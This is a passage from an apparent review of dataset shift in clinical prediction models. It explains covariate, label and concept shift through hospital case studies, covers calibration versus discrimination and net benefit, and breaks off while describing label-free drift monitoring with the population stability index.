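A new measurement method usually changes both the distribution of readings, $P(X)$, and the risk associated with a given reading, $P(Y\mid X)$. Suppose a laboratory adopts a kit that gives results 10% higher than the old one. A patient who would previously have had a reading of 300 now has a reading of 330, but the same risk as before. Readings are therefore higher overall, and a reading of 330 now indicates the risk that a reading of 300 used to indicate.

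Rotalinti and colleagues class new measurement methods only as covariate drift, which understates the problem. In one of their own examples, a software update to mammography equipment altered the images, and the share of women that an unchanged breast-screening model would have recalled for further tests tripled. Staff would have to reset the model's threshold for each software version.

A new assay can also detect things the old one missed. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older tests found it almost exclusively in patients having a heart attack, whereas high-sensitivity tests also detect it in many other conditions, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. A model that treats any detectable troponin as a sign of a heart attack would overestimate the risk.

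The kind of shift also depends on the model's inputs. If fewer people smoke and smoking is an input, the mix of inputs changes while a smoker's risk may stay the same, so this is covariate shift. If smoking is not an input, the same decline causes concept shift, because the risk for a patient of a given age falls. Early models for diagnosing COVID-19 had this problem with vaccination, which was not an input because no vaccine existed when researchers built them.

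### Patients, diseases and treatments

A business decision can change a hospital's patient mix. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and begins to admit their patients. The change is covariate shift if rural and urban patients with the same inputs have the same risk. It is also concept shift if, for example, rural patients wait longer before seeking care and the model has no input that records the delay.

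Patients' behaviour can change who comes for testing. After a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask for a test, as happened with genetic testing for breast cancer after Angelina Jolie spoke about her own test. Their data differ from those of earlier patients, and a smaller proportion of them are likely to have the condition.

Treatments change patients' actual risk. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of heart disease in England in which a model's risk predictions became less accurate over the years. The best explanation was the spread of statins, which lower cholesterol. This is concept shift, because inputs that once implied a high risk now imply a lower one.

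The death rate for a single diagnosis can fall quickly. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) covered 431,017 hospital stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Among patients with sepsis associated with the COVID-19 virus, mortality fell from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last. Mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis was stable at 14.5%. A model that learned the risk of viral sepsis in early 2020 would have predicted more than twice the actual death rate by late 2022. Better treatment, vaccination, new variants and a different mix of patients could all have contributed, but the overall rates don't show how much each did.

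### Codes, test orders and missing values

Hospitals can also change how they record a disease when the disease itself has not changed. When the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and cases recorded on admission rose 3.8-fold almost immediately, according to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite. Reported mortality among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had begun to apply the codes to milder cases. For a model that uses those codes as its label, this was more than pure label shift, because the kind of patient given the label changed along with the number of cases.

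A new coding system can change the recorded frequency of many diagnoses at once. When the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases gave way to the tenth, one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed in frequency by more than 20% in insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults. Such a switch changes $P(X)$ if the codes are model inputs, and changes the label itself if they define the outcome.

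Test orders reflect what clinicians suspect, so a model can use them to make predictions. Finlayson and colleagues describe another study in which the timing of the order was more useful for prediction than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital adds one of these tests to a standard set that every patient receives, the model may assign a higher risk to patients nobody was worried about.

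A missing or old result also carries information. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. Among 72 patients in the eight hours before circulatory failure, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. All these patients were about to deteriorate, so the low scores were wrong. The model had apparently learned that clinicians order lactate tests when they are concerned, and it treated an old result as a sign that they were not.

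BEACON's developers had checked stored data for this effect and found only a minor one. But they left out times when the blood pressure or lactate measurement was missing, which is when the problem occurs.

The risk associated with an old result therefore depends on staff's testing habits. If a hospital starts testing every patient each morning, or a shortage of nurses delays tests for sick patients, the same gap in the record corresponds to a different outcome risk, even though the disease has not changed. Alarms may also affect testing habits. The share of patients who had a lactate test within four hours was 74% after a BEACON alarm and 60% at comparison times, but clinicians may have ordered the extra tests because of the alarm or because they had noticed the deterioration themselves.

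### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organisation, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. The model estimates each patient's risk of a hospital stay within a year from 48 inputs, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory values. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019, tested it on data from the following year and then monitored its inputs after deployment.

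In mid-2023 the monitoring detected a change in one input, the patient's most recent value for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. An investigation traced the change to March 2023, when Clalit switched to a new testing kit across the organisation.

The switch between test kits was sudden, but the model's input changed gradually over the next 18 months because it holds each patient's most recent result, which stayed on the old scale until the next test. During that time the model received results from both kits, with nothing in this input to distinguish them.

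Noori and colleagues report that the team estimated the effect by running the model retrospectively every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By the end, the kit would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues say that even small drifts like this could lead to "clinically meaningful prediction errors", but the figures give little support for that here. They don't show whether accuracy fell or whether any patient lost a place in the nurses' queue, and a change of 0.1 points would matter only to patients close to a cut-off.

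The case is better evidence for the value of monitoring inputs. The outcome takes a year to observe, so a check against outcomes could not have fully assessed the mid-2023 predictions until mid-2024. Input monitoring, which doesn't require outcomes, detected the change within a few months.

### A new record system in intensive care

Replacing a hospital's record system can change almost every input on the same day. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 the hospital replaced its CareVue system with MetaVision. Each measurement received a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

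Most researchers who used the database could not see this effect because the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect patients' privacy. Earlier studies had therefore mixed all the years together in their training and test sets. Nestor and colleagues obtained permission to see the true year of care.

The study included 21,877 first stays in intensive care that lasted at least 36 hours. From the first 24 hours of data, the models predicted whether a patient would die in the unit and, separately, whether the stay would exceed three days. The inputs were seven demographic facts and 181 laboratory results and vital signs. For each measurement, the inputs also included whether staff had taken it in a given hour and how long ago they had last taken it.

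The researchers then compared the original item codes with a version that clinical experts had grouped by meaning. The experts merged the old and new codes for heart rate and combined glucose readings from finger pricks, serum and whole blood. They converted the values to common units and averaged them, which reduced 181 measurements to 68.

The table gives results for predicting death. For each test year from 2003 onward, the researchers retrained the models on all earlier years. The largest fall is the AUROC in 2003 minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

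| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall, original codes | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for time series) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network built to handle missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

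With the original codes, performance dropped sharply at the 2008 switch. The models had learned from item 211, the old code for heart rate, which was absent from the new records, so patients on continuous heart monitoring appeared to have no heart rate measurements. Performance did not recover quickly with yearly retraining, because several years of old records outweighed the new ones. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data.

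Automatic methods worked less well than expert grouping. Principal component analysis, which compresses many inputs into a few combinations, performed worse than the original codes. Software that grouped items by the words in their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not restore the performance of the other two models. For length of stay, where the effect was smaller, expert grouping reduced the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

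Mixing the years would have hidden much of this drop in performance. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues shuffled all the records together, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it on later years. With grouped inputs, the scores were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

The fall of 0.29 is best read as the effect of changing the codes without translating them for the model. It would probably be much smaller if a hospital matched each new code to its old one before the switch. The experts did this translation by hand when they grouped the codes, so their groups work only for the systems they have seen, and another hospital would need its own. The groups also don't correct for changes in the patients or their treatment.

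### COVID-19 and the sepsis alerts

The COVID-19 pandemic changed patients, disease and hospital routine within weeks. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained of too many sepsis alerts, and in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused alerts from the Epic sepsis model.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the sepsis model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

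| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but that alone can't explain the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The number of alerts also grew by 43%, so the remaining patients must have had higher scores.

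Two explanations for those scores imply different kinds of shift. Wong and colleagues think sicker patients can explain why a larger share had an alert. That would be covariate shift if the risk of sepsis for given inputs stayed the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the Michigan alerts spurious and says the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed. That would be concept shift, since a fever in April 2020 was more likely to come from a virus.

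The alert counts don't show which explanation is right, because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. The answer also depends on whether the label includes viral sepsis. If it does, some alerts for patients with COVID-19 would count as correct, since Shappell and colleagues found sepsis in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive test for the virus. Those alerts might still have been unhelpful, because many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infection.

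In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict at triage, when staff first assess urgency, whether a patient at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department in England would need admission. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the first national lockdown to 0.826 on 4,726 visits from the start of lockdown to the end of April 2020. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

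Fewer patients walked in, and fewer came with wounds. Patients were older and more likely to need admission, and staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of them. At a fixed sensitivity of 75%, the drop in performance appeared as more false alarms, in which the model predicted admission for patients who went home. In the first weeks of March, the patients had already begun to change, but the AUROC had not clearly fallen.

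Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether the data included more of the patients for whom the model had always performed poorly (covariate shift) or whether the rules for admission had changed (concept shift). Both are plausible, since the department was reorganising its work at the time. Five weeks of data from one hospital were not enough to separate the two, even with complete outcome data.

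### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Sudden shifts often follow a decision with a known date, such as a software update or a new coding system, so a hospital can prepare for them if the people who make the decision tell those who run the model. Other sudden shifts come from events outside the hospital, such as severe weather, and can end before anyone has investigated them. Noori and colleagues followed an Epic model in New York that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points on average, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from its usual 0.646.

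Some changes happen too gradually to be assigned a date. For example, as the bulb in an eye-testing chart dims over the years, patients appear to see less well. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency visits at a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017 with those of the next six years. Patients' average age rose by 1.7 years over those six years, and people returned to the department more often. Few individual inputs changed much, but a model trained to distinguish the earlier visits from the later ones achieved an AUROC of 0.70, well above chance.

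The mix of presenting complaints, the reasons for visits that staff enter at triage, was an exception to this slow change. It differed strongly from the training years in all but one of the 24 quarters. Such a large difference so soon after training could reflect how staff chose from the list of complaints as much as why patients came, but Williams and colleagues did not test this.

Seasonal changes recur each year, so a model trained on full years of data has seen winter patients, but the mix of patients in January still differs from the yearly average. In Southampton, breathing rate became more important to the model's predictions in December 2019, possibly because of influenza, and again in March 2020 with COVID-19. Relying too much on the season also causes errors. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza in the United States from web searches, relied heavily on the usual winter pattern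 and completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

Some shifts go away on their own. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) compared hospital patients from 2021 and 2023 with a model's training data. Lactate and albumin, a blood protein, differed significantly in 2021 but not in 2023, and the study attributes the earlier difference to COVID-19. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the shift had disappeared. But if it had, a hospital that retrained its model only on the 2021 data would have fitted it to patients unlike those it later treated.

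## What changed data do to a model's predictions

A model's risk estimates can become wrong while it still ranks patients well by risk. Most studies that followed unchanged models for several years found this pattern. Some changes in the data also worsen the ranking, and others harm neither the ranking nor the estimates.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

If 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so its PPV is 80/170, or 47%. If the disease then becomes half as common and nothing else changes, the alert flags 40 of the 50 patients with the disease and 95 of the 950 without it. Its PPV falls to 40/135, or 30%, so staff who had learned to expect about half the alerts to be real would find that fewer than a third are.

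This is pure label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same because they depend only on the scores within each group, patients with the outcome and patients without it, and label shift doesn't change those scores. The same problem arises when developers add extra cases of a rare disease to a test set. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that predictive values from such sets may not apply to routine practice. If half the test patients had the disease, the alert above would have a PPV of 89%.

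Label shift also makes the risk estimates wrong. The factor by which it changes every patient's odds is here

$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.10/0.90}=\frac{9}{19}\approx 0.47$$

A patient whose stated risk is 30% has stated odds of 0.30/0.70. The true odds and the true risk are then

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{9}{19}\approx 0.203 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.203}{1+0.203}\approx 0.17$$

The same calculation gives the true risk for any other estimate.

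| Stated risk | 5% | 10% | 19% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2.4% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 42% | 81% |

Every estimate is too high, but the model still ranks patients in the same order. The calibration slope is still 1, and the intercept is ln(9/19), or −0.75. If doctors treat patients with a risk of at least 10%, they will treat everyone with a stated risk between 10% and 19%, although these patients' true risk is below the threshold. The overestimates don't change decisions about other patients.

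*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mainly affects children. They occurred in 2.4% of patients in the Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in the Fuzhou cohort, so the odds differed by a factor of about 4.4. The researchers attributed the model's miscalibration to this difference and adjusted only the intercept, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. This correction is right only under pure label shift, where the outcome becomes more or less common but the characteristics of patients with and without it stay the same. If one hospital also records milder cases, the true odds will change more for some patients than for others.

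### When the mix of patients changes

Covariate shift can have the opposite effect, lowering the AUROC while every risk estimate stays correct. Suppose a model correctly gives half of a hospital's patients a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. Its AUROC is 0.74. The hospital then sends most of its low-risk patients elsewhere, and 90% of those who remain have a 50% risk. The AUROC falls to 0.57 because, in most pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, both now have the same score. Retraining on the same inputs would not help, since the model already gives each patient the right risk.

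When the mix of patients changes, a model's risk estimates stay accurate only if they were accurate for each kind of patient, not just on average. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone in a group where half the patients have a true risk of 10% and the other half 30%. If the lower-risk patients come to make up 80% of the group, the average true risk drops to 14%, and the model overpredicts even though the risk for each kind of patient hasn't changed.

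### Kidney injury and heart surgery

In the best-known study of calibration drift, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues followed seven models for nine years. The models predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. Some were regressions and others were machine-learning models, including a random forest and a neural network. The researchers trained all seven on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them, unchanged, on each later year's admissions.

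Van Calster and colleagues describe seven models that predicted kidney injury in admitted patients. As the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, the models' discrimination held steady, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but all seven overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury. The models diverged when the associations between inputs and outcome changed.

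The fall in the outcome rate would explain only a moderate error. Under pure label shift, a drop from 7.7% to 6.2% lowers every patient's odds of the outcome by about a fifth, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have a true risk of about 25%.

The study does not show that machine-learning models resist drift better in general. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, Davis (2017) also modelled death within 30 days of admission and found that a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. A review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, describes a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression stayed better calibrated than tree-based models. Its calibration slope remained about 1 in later periods, while theirs were between 0.88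 and 0.93. A hospital therefore can't infer from the type of model how long its calibration will last.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. At the start of the period, the model predicted about 1.4 deaths for each one that occurred, and at the end it predicted about 2.7. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

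The predictions rose because the patients' recorded risk factors worsened (covariate shift). For example, patients were older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, so the same risk factors now carried a lower risk of death (concept shift). The improvement varied between risk factors. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that factors such as left ventricular function (how well the heart's main chamber pumps) and surgery on the thoracic aorta had come to carry less risk than in the unchanged model.

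Hospitals also use such scores to judge surgical results, so errors like this affect more than the advice given to individual patients. By the end of the period, a unit whose patients had an average predicted risk of 7.6% could have had a death rate of 5%, nearly twice the national average, and still appeared better than expected.

### Why the ranking usually lasts longer

Better care often lowers risk for nearly everyone, which makes a model's estimates too high without changing who is at greatest risk. Even when individual risk factors gain or lose importance, the changes can partly cancel out. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined deaths in a registry of intensive care units in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. But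 when the researchers tested a model on patients from outside its training period, its discrimination was maintained and its calibration slope stayed near 1. Only the calibration intercept changed, as the model came to overpredict death.

A change in how common the outcome is doesn't by itself show whether a model will over- or underpredict. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score built on 2015 data, unchanged, to four later surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, and the calibration slope within 0.02 of 1. The prevalence of suicide attempts was 8.6% in 2015 and 0.9 percentage points higher in 2023. Label shift alone would have made the score underpredict. But the adolescents' answers had also changed, which alone would have raised the average predicted risk by 1.9 percentage points. The score therefore overpredicted,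 with about 90 attempts for every 100 predicted.

The error also shrank after 2017. There were 83 attempts for every 100 expected that year, 92 in 2019 and 102 in 2021. Someone who checked the score only in 2015 and 2021 would have concluded that it had not drifted.

*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* found a larger loss of calibration than of discrimination in a model of severe tooth loss. Between 2016 and 2024, its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, while the number of actual cases for every 100 the model predicted fell from 101 to 79. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is usually more vulnerable than discrimination, both over time and when a model moves to a new hospital.

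This is only a tendency, and it does not hold when the inputs themselves break. The Boston intensive care models, for example, lost much of their ranking ability after the change of record system. The evidence is also skewed towards the measures that researchers choose to report. A review of models for cardiovascular disease, *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, found that many of the studies did not report calibration. Without that baseline, researchers cannot measure how far a model's calibration has drifted.

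Poor calibration in new patients is not always caused by drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 later patients and found an AUROC of 0.88 but a calibration slope of 0.58, meaning the predicted risks were far too extreme. Neither the frequency of the outcome nor any of the six inputs had changed significantly. A sample this small could miss a real shift, but overfitting during development would also produce a low slope.

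### Four deployed systems

Most of these studies applied models to stored data. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead examined four systems that staff at a large health care organisation were using in routine care. The study excluded any system whose developers had retrained it or changed its threshold during the observation period. It followed the four systems for 18 to 24 months, collected between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions from each, and used the inputs available at the time of each prediction.

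System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C uses laboratory results and other records to support diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days. The figures below compare validation before deployment, the first six months of use and later months.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
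|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

The clearest evidence that calibration worsened before discrimination comes from System A. In its first six months, the 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope (0.82 to 0.94) was below the interval from validation (0.97 to 1.05), while the AUROC intervals overlapped. When the slope later fell to 0.71, a patient whose predicted odds were ten times another's had actual odds only about five times as high.

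System D does not fit the pattern because it lost more AUROC than any other system (0.07), but its calibration slope fell least. Its AUROC dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, while the confidence interval for its slope still included 1. A hospital that monitored only calibration slopes would have been slow to notice the decline.

The size of the error in an individual patient's risk is harder to determine. The meaning of an intercept depends on whether the analyst fixes the slope at 1 or estimates both together, and it is unclear from Kopanitsa's methods which applies. For a patient to whom System A gave a 9% risk, close to the average, the later figures imply a true risk of about 6% if the slope was fixed and 12% if both were estimated. The table therefore shows that calibration worsened, but not whether the typical patient's predicted risk was too high or too low.

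Kopanitsa then compared monthly changes in calibration slope with changes in the patients and in the data feed. The coefficients are standardised so that readers can compare them. A negative coefficient means the slope was lower when the indicator was higher.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
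| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Frequency of the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs were clearly associated with worse calibration in all four systems, and demographics were not. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. When Kopanitsa left out one system at a time, the data-feed indicators still explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation, compared with 5% to 7% for the population indicators.

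These are associations, and missing data may not have caused the decline. A busier ward, for example, could both delay data entry and change which patients go to intensive care. The pooled analysis allowed for a steady trend over time but could not rule out such a shared cause. Clinicians also acted on the predictions. If they prevented some of the events that System A had correctly predicted, its high-risk estimates would look too high even if the data had not changed. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem with outcome labels in general.

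The study has one author and covers one organisation. It doesn't name the systems or their suppliers, so outsiders can't check the results against other hospitals that use the same systems. It is useful evidence that calibration can decline within months in live use, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere or how large the decline usually is.

### Whether worse calibration changes decisions

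Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported a more reassuring result from two German hospitals in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They built separate models to predict acute kidney injury, sepsis and delirium for a community hospital in Nürtingen and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. They trained the models on data from earlier years and tested them on data from 2018 to 2021 at the first hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the second.

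No AUROC differed significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. The researchers suspect that the labels explain the difference. They identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes entered at discharge, which depend on coding practice, and kidney injury from a rule based largely on laboratory values. To test two other explanations, they shrank the kidney-injury dataset and made the outcome rarer, but neither change produced a calibration shift.

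To judge whether the shifts mattered for care, the researchers calculated net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. With $N$ patients and a risk threshold $t$,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true alerts}}{N}-\frac{\text{false alerts}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, nine false warnings cancel out one correct one. The alert in the earlier example therefore has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.090/9 = 0.070 when 10% of patients have the disease. When 5% have it, the net benefit falls to 0.040 − 0.095/9 = 0.029. Warning about every patient would give −0.056 and warning about nobody would give 0, so the alert is still worth having even though 70% of its warnings are false.

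Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant difference in net benefit between any two years at the thresholds they considered relevant. They had adjusted the data so that the outcome was equally common in each year. The adjustment isolates changes in the model's performance, but it excludes the loss of net benefit that comes from a rarer outcome.

In Nürtingen, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Alerts per sepsis case therefore rose from about seven to ten, which would have meant more work for staff. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it reflects the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Alert rates in Bad Oeynhausen stayed stable.

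Net benefit barely reflects this extra work because the sepsis threshold was so low. At a threshold of 2.67%, about 36 false alerts cancel out one correct alert. If nearly all of the additional 5.3 alerts per 100 patients were false, they would lower net benefit by only about 0.0015. That is almost a tenth of the most the model could achieve, but a statistical test could easily fail to detect it. The study supports the view that calibration can shift without making a model useless, but it doesn't show that the shift placed no burden on the people answering the alerts.

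Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which develops hospital software. The study simulated deployment on stored records and evaluated predictions at the end of each stay, when the record is fullest. Stored records rarely contain the late and missing inputs that accompanied the decline in Kopanitsa's systems, which may be one reason the German models held up better.

### The 91% figure

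The much-quoted estimate that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They applied four types of model to 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training on one year of data and measuring how the error changed as the model aged.

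Only four of the 32 datasets came from health care, and those concerned delays before patients' examinations at outpatient facilities. The others covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the weather in Basel. None of the models predicted a disease or a death. The overall figure of 91% also can't be applied to the health care datasets alone. About 12 of the 128 combinations did not degrade, and if all of those were health care combinations, only four or five of the 16 in that group would have degraded.

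The figure includes both gradual and sudden increases in error, so it does not measure harm. All the models predicted quantities, such as minutes of delay, and the researchers measured squared error, which cannot be converted into a loss of AUROC or calibration. They also chose datasets without abrupt changes, though a hospital can expect some.

One model of patient traffic kept almost the same error for several years even though the data drifted downward. On another dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear regression trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone does not explain a model's failure or justify retraining it.

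### Harmless drift and hidden losses

Drift is harmless when it affects inputs that the model barely uses, or when the model already estimates risk correctly for the patients who have become more common. It also doesn't affect care when the estimates change but stay on the same side of the threshold, as for the patient whose risk is 42% rather than 60%.

Patients can change considerably with little effect on a model's performance, as happened with EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019. The share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%, and surgery on the aorta rose from 7% to 11% of the total. The quarterly AUROC varied between 0.82 and 0.89, and neither discrimination nor calibration changed substantially over the period. The model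 overestimated mortality from the start, so the later changes in patients did not cause that error.

Stable averages can also hide important errors. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk, and the true risk is 9% for nine-tenths of them and 19% for the rest. The average is exactly right, but the model understates the smaller group's risk by almost half. *Perioperative risk scores* similarly notes that surgical models can rank patients well and still give wrong risks to particular subgroups.

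EuroSCORE II overestimated mortality in the Dutch national registry, but an earlier study at a single Dutch centre found that it underestimated mortality there. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the centre's patients were only a subset of those in the registry. Surgeons who relied on the national result would expect the model to overestimate risk, but at that centre it may have underestimated it.

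Vela and colleagues similarly found that in some of their models, the median error stayed low while the gap between the best and worst predictions widened. Reporting only the median would have made these models seem to be working well.

Checking each subgroup separately would reveal such losses, but small subgroups have few outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. The Dutch registry recorded an average of 103 deaths per quarter across 16 centres, so an average centre would need about four years to reach 100 deaths, and longer for any one type of operation.

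## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

A hospital that checks a model only against outcomes may learn of a problem months or years late. In the meantime, staff can compare the model's current inputs and predictions with earlier ones without knowing the outcomes. This comparison can show that the data have changed, but not that the predictions have become worse.

### The steps of label-free monitoring

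Let $P_{ref}$ be the distribution of the data in an earlier period and $P_{cur}$ the distribution in a recent one. Guan and colleagues describe monitoring as a repeated check of whether some distance $\delta$ between the two exceeds a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta(P_{ref},P_{cur})>\epsilon$$

In practice the team running the model has to take six steps.

1. Choose a reference set, such as records from a period when the model worked acceptably.
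2. Choose a live window, such as the last 14 days or the last 1,000 patients.
3. Reduce each record to something comparable, which may be a single input, a few summary numbers or the model's prediction.
4. Compute the distance between the reference set and the live window.
5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the limit.
6. Investigate the cause and decide whether the model needs a check against outcomes.

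The reference set determines which changes the team will see. Using training data from a research warehouse as the reference would set off alarms on the first day, because Ötles and colleagues found that most inputs differed between the warehouse and the live feed. Data from a silent run avoid this problem. A reference set that moves forward in time detects sudden changes but can miss slow ones, since each month may differ little from the one before.

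Window length also matters. A short window responds quickly but contains few patients, while a long one still contains mostly old data for some time after a sudden change.

Tests work poorly on records with thousands of inputs or on raw images, so the data must first be reduced. The easiest way is to test only the model's predictions. If the average predicted risk rises from 4% to 6%, something the model uses has changed. Changes in inputs that the model does not use will cause no alarm, which is usually an advantage. However, two changes can cancel out in the prediction, for example if patients become older but their laboratory results improve.

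### Distances and tests

The population stability index (PSI) compares two histograms. The analyst sorts the reference values into bins and counts the share of reference values $p_i$ and live values $q_i$ in each bin:

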